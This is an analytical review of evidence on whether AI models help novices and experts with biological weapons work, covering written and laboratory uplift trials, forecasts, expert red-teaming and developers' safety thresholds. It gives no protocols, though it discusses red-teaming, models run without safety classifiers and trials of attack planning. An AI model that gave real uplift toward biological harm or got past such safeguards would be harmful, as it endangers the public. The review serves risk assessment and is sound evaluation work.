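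Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the AI group was about 3.4 times as likely to answer correctly. That is a large improvement, although novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

The results varied widely between benchmarks:

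| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
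| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored higher than virologists. This addresses one of the main doubts about benchmarks, whether people without training can use a model's knowledge. People with degrees in subjects such as English and film could use much of it, at least on questions that experts had already written out clearly.

On most benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models to help them, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of the models' abilities. This comparison somewhat overstates the novices' shortfall, because they had to choose between models without knowing which would do best. Even so, some participants would probably have scored higher by copying a model's answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, while 83% of the AI users tried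 to verify what the models told them.

A trial with inexperienced users can understate how much a model could help someone who used it well. Novices with AI beat the best model working alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because some participants had found its questions online.

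The Long-Form Virology task showed no benefit from AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of AI's help on such tasks may come from finding the right source, and a trial that supplies the source will not measure that help. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version, which makes the comparison between participants and models unreliable.

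The headline interval also depends on only ten participants, all from non-STEM backgrounds. They answered the questions on the six conventional benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. This design usefully compares each person with themselves, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing models and writing prompts. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task in one condition.

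In their written comments, 89.6% of the study's participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would fail against a dangerous request, because several of the benchmarks contain questions that a model has little reason to refuse. When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

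Participants were also overconfident. Novices with AI averaged about 45% accuracy when they said they were 100% confident, compared with about 35% for those without AI. A wrong answer has no practical consequences in a written trial, but someone following a protocol might not discover the mistake until after weeks of work.

### A larger trial with a stricter test

The main evidence against a general trend towards large effects comes from a trial of a pre-release Amazon model, published in July 2026 by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The trial produced results from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one college-level life sciences course but had not completed a degree in the field.

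The trial divided the biology participants into three groups. One group of 45 spent a day planning an attack with only the internet, then revised the plan with AI on a second day. Another 45 had only the internet, and 49 had AI from the start. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the scale. It had to meet both conditions for people writing a plan from scratch and again for people revising one. The radiological scenario met this standard, but biology did not and showed the least uplift of the four domains.

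The model could still have helped with biology despite this finding, because a small but real gain would fail the test, as would a large gain that appeared only when people wrote new plans. By comparison, the 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would narrowly miss the 10% requirement, which is 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

The people who revised their plans with AI also had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised its plans without AI. This weakness in the design should have made the model look more helpful than it was. Because the biology plans did not pass even with the extra time, the negative result is more convincing.

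The tasks may explain part of the difference between this trial's results and the UK institute's. Amazon's participants had to plan an entire attack, from acquiring materials to evading the authorities, as the RAND teams did in 2024. In the trials with the largest effects, participants had to write a single protocol or answer specific questions. AI may help much more with well-defined scientific problems than with combining many steps into a workable plan. However, the trials used different models, so this remains a hypothesis. Anthropic's acquisition trials are also evidence against it, since participants had to write a comprehensive plan and the effect was large, though these trials had far fewer people.

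### Why the multipliers cannot be averaged

The table lists the results in order of publication. A dash in the interval column marks a result reported as a single figure.

| Trial | Participants | Model and safeguards | Outcome | Result with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Two 2023 models, safeguards on | Attack plan, scored 1–9 | 3.30 against 3.52 | −1.2 to +0.8 points (calculated) |
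| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD biologists | GPT-4 without refusals | Accuracy, scored 1–10 | +0.88 points | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | GPT-4, safeguards on | Accuracy, scored 1–10 | +0.25 points | – |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Opus 4, safeguards off | Acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score | – |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Sonnet 4, safeguards off | Acquisition plan | 1.70 times the score | – |
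| Anthropic, November 2025 | PhD-level | Opus 4.5 | Virology protocol | 1.97 times the score | – |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Non-experts | AI models | Feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several models, safeguards on | Correct answers | 4.16 times the odds (about 5% to 17%) | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level, reportedly 33 | Mythos Preview | Virology protocol, scored 0–1 | 0.64 against 0.37 | – |
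| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 139 with some biology | Pre-release Amazon model | Attack plan, expert ratings | No material uplift | – |

The six multipliers from the table, including 1.7 for Mythos Preview, average 2.8, but this average has no useful meaning. Two are ratios of odds and four are ratios of scores. Converting the odds wouldn't make the average meaningful, because a ratio of scores depends on how the grader numbers the scale. If AI raises a plan's score from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, the score doubles. If the grader numbers the same scale from 0 to 8, the same improvement raises the score from 1 to 3, tripling it.

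The control group's score also affects which result looks larger. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study improved by a factor of about 3.4, twice the factor for the biologists using Mythos Preview. But the novices gained 12 percentage points, while the biologists gained 27 points on the scale used in their trial.

Differences between graders can be just as large. Gupta and colleagues asked technical and operational experts how likely each AI-assisted biological plan was to cause mass casualties. For the same plans, the technical experts' average estimate was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. Changing the grading panel could therefore shift a result more than changing the model.

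The trials also differ in their users and models. Averaging a ratio for novices using a 2025 model with one for PhD biologists using a 2026 model would give a number that describes neither group. The average would also be biased towards large effects, because it would leave out the RAND, OpenAI and Amazon trials, which did not report ratios. Those three trials found the least benefit from AI, and together they had far more participants than Anthropic's trials.

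## Human trials in the laboratory

A written protocol is dangerous only if someone can carry it out. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work comes from one trial of 153 participants in the summer of 2025. It found no clear benefit, even though novices using much the same models had improved greatly on written questions. In November 2026, a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and chat logs traced some failures to bad advice from the models.

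### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and the group averaged just under 5 on a 30-point scale of relevant laboratory experience.

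The trial randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet-only control group. The AI group could use the web and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of general training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

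The control group's computers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show. Four control participants admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding their results did not change the conclusions. Neither group could study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help by email or on a forum.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series, which modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself, and the tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

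Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a protocol, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

An attacker's work would be harder than the trial in some ways, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the cloning and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. Active Site also notes that the harmless virus is generally easier to make than influenza. The trial was harder in other ways, since a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks of half-days and could ask other people for advice under a pretext.

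The trial was more rigorous than most of the written trials. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. After the trial, though, the researchers lowered one threshold, cutting the amount of virus required by four-fifths to match what their own staff could produce with the supplied materials. They made that change before finding out who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

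### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
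| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, gave a p-value of 0.059. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, but this comparison is less reliable because the people who stay to the end of a trial may differ between groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell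 culture about six days sooner, which makes it fairly likely that AI helped with this task.

The AI group's lead in virus production was partly due to its lead in cell culture. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, and more of the AI group did so. Among those who completed cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI group (26%) produced enough virus, compared with 9 of 42 in the control group (21%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 1.23 times the control group's among these participants, compared with 1.54 times among all participants.

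Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and pulls each task's estimate towards the average for all the tasks, most strongly where there is little data. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. On the same assumptions, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all.

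This pooled estimate makes better use of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the method after the trial, knowing that few people had finished. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. A modest benefit is therefore the most likely explanation of the data, although it is still plausible that there was no benefit.

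Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the control group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A group in which more people start a task will therefore tend to lead at several steps in a row. A separate analysis avoids this problem by counting only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

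Partial progress matters because someone who has completed most of a task might finish it with more time, but it doesn't guarantee success. In the cloning task, the AI group led at every step except the last, where more of the control group succeeded.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, they planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The simulations' predictions for the control group were about right for cell culture but far too high for the other two core tasks, cloning (58.5% predicted, 18% actual) and virus production (42% predicted, 12% actual).

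With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% without AI to 12.3% with it. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rise to 17.4%. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect would require more than 300 people per group.

Active Site warns in its paper on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's.

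The trial is more informative about large effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models would not have raised the share of novices completing the sequence by as much as 10 percentage points under these conditions.

Low statistical power also can't explain the whole gap between the written and laboratory results. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' written trial, who used models of the same generation, were about 3.4 times as likely to answer correctly with AI. That trial's interval, converted to risk ratios, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with Active Site's 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. Refusals don't explain the gap either, because the written trial kept its models' safeguards on and the laboratory trial ran without classifiers.

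### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
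| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of the other 30 people, all biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. The forecast was clearly too high for these models and this timetable, regardless of the trial's power to detect smaller effects.

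The virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do unaided. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' median forecasts imply that AI would make it twice as likely. This pattern may be chance, since there were only 17 virologists, or specialists who do this work every day may forget how hard it was to learn.

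Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the trial implied about the risk of disaster. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. The forecasters thought novices' laboratory skill affected the risk, but that a fivefold increase in success would raise the risk by much less than five times.

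The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many of the 2025 models' mistakes newer models avoid.

### Two smaller pilots

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a similar experiment with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the web, and five used only the web. Participants had two attempts at a harmless, routine task with bacteria that took three days.

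*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five AI users and one of the five controls finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four AI users and three controls had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two controls. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the study cannot show what either group would have achieved without that help.

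The observations are more useful than the numbers. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but participants complained that its answers took so long to read that they slowed the work.

Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024, using basic laboratory protocols. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that its model helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the control group, which had only the web. This left little room for AI to improve the results.

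The Los Alamos researchers recommend avoiding this problem by choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. But if a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group finishes it, as in Active Site's trial, the trial can't detect a moderate benefit. Recording intermediate steps, as both teams did, partly solves both problems.

### Wrong advice

Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but were only about as likely to request the right ones. This suggested that bad advice offset some of the benefit, though the original analysis didn't establish how much.

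In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the records to examine a part of the cloning task that required no laboratory skill. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A model with the right information should have been able to answer both questions.

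In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested any materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most appeared to have the right plan but lack the skill to carry it out. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to check what each person used in their final attempt.

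| AI users in the cloning task | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right DNA pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | not separated | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Only 29 of the 56 people who requested materials therefore reached the hands-on work with a choice that could have succeeded. The others had already made a mistake that manual skill could not fix.

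The 41% probably overstates how well the other participants would have done with good advice. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able. Rodriguez and colleagues also classified people by their last attempt, so anyone who started with a workable choice, failed in the laboratory and then switched to a wrong one would count as having chosen wrongly, which would leave some laboratory failures out of the calculation. With only 29 people, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

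Even so, the correction could matter a great deal. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the control group who did complete it. The AI group's slight disadvantage would have become a 1.75-fold advantage. This is an upper estimate for one task, and it doesn't show that AI would have made a significant difference to the core sequence, which also required success at virus production.

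A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger benefit, because wrong advice from the 2025 models caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these damaging mistakes. Better models would have helped very little if lack of manual skill had caused nearly all the failures.

That remains a prediction, because testing a newer model on a question that participants got wrong in 2025 shows whether its answer has improved, but not whether a novice would follow the answer and succeed. The researchers also chose this part of the task because they expected models to be able to help with it. Improvement here doesn't imply equal improvement in virus production, where success depends more on handling living cells.

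Repeating the trial would settle more questions. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By his figures, LAB-Bench cost more, at $2.9 million, and the Virology Capabilities Test cost less, at an estimated $0.4 million. Time is a bigger problem than money, because companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to judge the models released in between.

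### How well novices used the models

Participants might have got poor answers because they asked poor questions. The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most were trying. But their use varied greatly, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of unhealthy cells or unfamiliar equipment might have got them much better advice. Their training covered general prompting techniques but deliberately left out examples from the study's tasks.

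Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation increase in usage, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, too wide to support much of a conclusion either way. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

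General ability seems to have mattered about as much as access to AI. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while those in the AI group had 1.8 times the odds. A trial of average novices could therefore underestimate what an unusually capable novice would achieve, with or without AI.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helpful, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI users were probably reacting to the models' shortcomings and not just to the difficulty of the work.

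The effects of poor questions and wrong answers are hard to separate, because a better model can make up for a vague question. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models handle low-quality prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Newer models may therefore help novices more even if novices get no better at using them.

Righetti adds that outsiders may later build tools that make the same model easier to use. He says it is unknown whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory, and he argues against relying on such trials alone.

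### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many sceptics expected a result like Active Site's because they think tacit knowledge is the main obstacle for novices. Tacit knowledge includes physical skill, judgement that specialists could explain but usually don't, and know-how divided among the members of a team. AI may be able to supply the judgement, but a text conversation is a poor way to teach physical skill.

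The trial provides evidence for this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like more easily from a demonstration. Even after the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice in the cloning task failed to complete it. Most people who succeeded at cell culture, with or without AI, then failed to produce enough virus. The Los Alamos researchers also regard skill as one of the main barriers to making a biological weapon.

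In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity specialists shouldn't rely on the need for tacit knowledge as protection. They say the term covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

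They mainly argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year. They also argue that training materials are easy to find and many protocols tolerate mistakes.

These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most students learn it from teachers, in laboratories where someone can correct them, so the examples are weaker evidence about a person working alone. Active Site's control group, which had no teacher and no AI, is better evidence, and it partly supports each side. In that group, 55% of the novices succeeded at cell culture, which many people had thought depended on personal instruction, but only 12% produced enough virus and fewer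 than 7% completed the core sequence.

Inexperience is therefore an obstacle that stops most novices within eight weeks, but practice can reduce it. How much protection it offers depends on whether a would-be attacker would keep going for months or years after repeated failures. No trial has tested that, and we can't learn much about it from paid volunteers with a fixed end date.

AI could also change which skills matter. Jia and colleagues place working out why an experiment failed among the slowest skills to learn, but models already outperform most virologists at it on written tests. A novice with enough manual skill to follow a protocol might rely on a model for that judgement. The 2025 trial gives little sign that this happened often, but the models it tested got simpler things wrong.

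### No trials with trained biologists

All three laboratory trials studied novices. No laboratory trial published by mid-2026 appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists, and the newer laboratory work with AI has no comparison group of biologists working without it. This gap matters because trained biologists can better question a model and check its answers, and they already have the manual skills that Active Site's novices lacked.

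A biologist who could already do the task has less to gain from AI, which might mostly save time. People with good general training who lack one or two specific skills could gain the most. Neither Active Site's result nor the written trials with PhD biologists shows how large that gain would be.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI designs the work and scientists carry it out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a common, harmless cloning procedure. Scientists tested the changes, and the model used the results to propose more. The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA as the standard procedure.

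The result shows that a model can learn from real experiments and improve a laboratory method with very little human guidance. Researchers repeated the final tests three times, which matters because several promising early results shrank when retested. Part of the improvement came from a combination of proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had used this way before.

But the 79-fold figure compares two procedures and doesn't measure biological uplift. No group of scientists tried to improve the standard procedure without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gain they would have achieved. The standard procedure also works well enough for many purposes, and a higher yield of clones doesn't make a whole project 79 times as likely to succeed. OpenAI doesn't expect the new DNA-joining method to replace the standard one in most applications.

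The same project tested whether a robot could do the scientists' manual work. The robot carried out both the standard procedure and one of the model's improved versions. The relative improvement was similar to what human researchers had measured, but the robot's absolute yields were about ten times lower than theirs. If such robots become reliable and widely available, manual skill will matter less, and trials in which people do all the physical work will become a poorer guide to what someone could achieve with AI.

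Automated laboratories already allow experiments on a much larger scale. Scientific American reports that a system developed by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. That reduction was measured against an earlier result from a Stanford laboratory, so this project doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the automation either.

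In November 2026 OpenAI released 100 tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which existing tests may not capture. Using raw data should make the benchmark more realistic than questions based on polished figures from scientific papers, but the benchmark still tests the model alone.

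A trial with trained biologists would be harder to run than Active Site's, because biologists are more expensive to recruit and their skills vary so much that two small groups could easily differ by chance. One solution is to compare each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices, using two different tasks of similar difficulty in random order. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because it will take several attempts to work out what counts as success in original research.

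## Expert red-teaming, developers' safety decisions and misuse reports

Trained biologists test AI models mostly in red-teaming exercises, which usually have no control group. Developers combine the experts' findings with benchmark scores and trial results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and official assessments cite those decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of evidence by describing how scientists had used its models for worrying biological research.

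### What experts add

Benchmark questions have answers written in advance, but a specialist can ask the model for something nobody has done before and judge whether the result is novel, correct and usable. A novel idea may be wrong, and a correct protocol may be unusable because it omits an essential detail. Specialists can also notice kinds of mistakes that no test designer anticipated.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found mistakes of this kind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. Sixteen participants used the model to prepare reports on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 on one about rare earths. Graders gave the highest rating to a report by a team of phage specialists, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

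Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered and how new an idea was. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated small variations on existing work.

A fixed test would probably miss these weaknesses, because the question writers have already chosen which details to include, a choice that a researcher planning a new project has to make. Red-teaming can therefore show why a model that beats specialists on written questions is still an unreliable research partner.

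Developers also invite outside testers. Anthropic's own expert red-teamers tested Claude Opus 4.5, and the company separately tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testers may know things about past weapons programmes that a company's contractors do not.

### Where red-teaming falls short

Without a control group, experts have to guess what people could have done without the model. The graders in the Mythos 5.2 exercise estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in the phage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If they spent about 16 hours, or two working days, on the task, the model made the work more than seven times faster by the graders' estimate.

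Nobody checked this estimate by asking a similar group to do the task unaided. It also covers the time needed to write reports that the graders considered largely unfeasible, so a sevenfold speedup may not bring anyone closer to a workable plan.

Small panels add further uncertainty. With 16 people per scenario, one unusually able team can produce the best result. The choice of graders also matters, as it did in Amazon's uplift trial. Participants' difficulties with the software around a model can make the model look weaker than it is. Teams using Mythos 5.2 reported significant problems of this kind, which a better product might remove.

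Developers rarely publish what test results would have changed their conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but wants to know how high the scores would have had to be to change it. Without this, readers can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is close to the danger level or far below it. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden change, such as someone finding a way to compensate for the model's poor judgement.

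Ho and Berg's complaint that companies leave out harmless details of their tests also applies to red-teaming. An assessor who doesn't know the number of experts, the scoring scale or the pass mark has to trust the company's summary.

### The parts of a safety decision

A developer's safety decision has four parts: a threshold, a set of tests, a judgement about whether the model reaches the threshold, and the safeguards that follow. Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 is an example.

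The threshold, which Anthropic now calls CB-1, concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, the test is whether a model could significantly help such people make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it. As with other developers' thresholds, "significantly" is not defined numerically.

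Anthropic then ran about ten kinds of test on Opus 4, including uplift trials, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, multiple-choice questions and short exercises in computational biology. Based on the results, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" standard, which combines filters for dangerous requests with tighter security against theft of the model.

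OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, treating it as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called both decisions precautionary. The safeguards included automated monitoring of conversations and action against the accounts of people who broke the rules.

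OpenAI's threshold compares the help a novice gets from the model with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. This unusual baseline stays fixed as companies release better models, so a model could cross the threshold even if it added little to what people can get from other AI models today.

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below its danger threshold so that it has time to respond. In August 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for helping people with few resources to cause mass casualties. That result called for closer study and precautions, but it didn't mean the model had reached the danger threshold.

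| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out |
| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | Meaningful help for novices | Precautionary "High" |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Significant help for attackers with few resources | Early-warning level reached |
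| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Probably crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 (replacing rare experts) | Not crossed, but "much less clear" than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 crossed; CB-2 not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | Beam | Material added risk compared with similar open-weight models | "Limited" |

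### What "could not rule out" means

A developer that adds safeguards because it "could not rule out" danger is requiring evidence that a model is safe before releasing it without them. This makes sense if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones.

Suppose that safeguards do 1 unit of harm through lost business and refusals of legitimate requests. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without them would do 100 units of harm, of which they would prevent 80. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 80, or 1.25%, so a company that is 95% sure its model is harmless should still add them.

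Anthropic's decision to take precautions with Opus 4 in May 2025 can therefore be right even if the model probably provides little biological uplift. Participants in Active Site's trial could use Opus 4, among other models, and the trial found no clear benefit. That result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's decision, because the company never claimed to have shown that Opus 4 would help novices succeed in a laboratory.

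A company is also more likely to report that it has not ruled out danger if its tests are weak. A company that had run no tests could truthfully report the same. The finding may therefore reflect either a highly capable model or poor testing.

An assessor who has already counted the tests should give no further weight to a developer's decision to take precautions, since the developer based it on those tests. If the developer has withheld some results, the decision is weak evidence of what they show. For example, a cautious developer might take precautions with 95% of the models that cross its threshold and 60% of those that don't. An assessor who initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model had crossed it should raise that to only about 15% on learning of the precautions.

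Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made precautionary announcements between May and August 2025. The companies used overlapping benchmarks and similar reasoning, so a weakness in the tests could have affected all three decisions. The announcements are therefore weaker evidence that AI had become dangerous than three independent findings would be.

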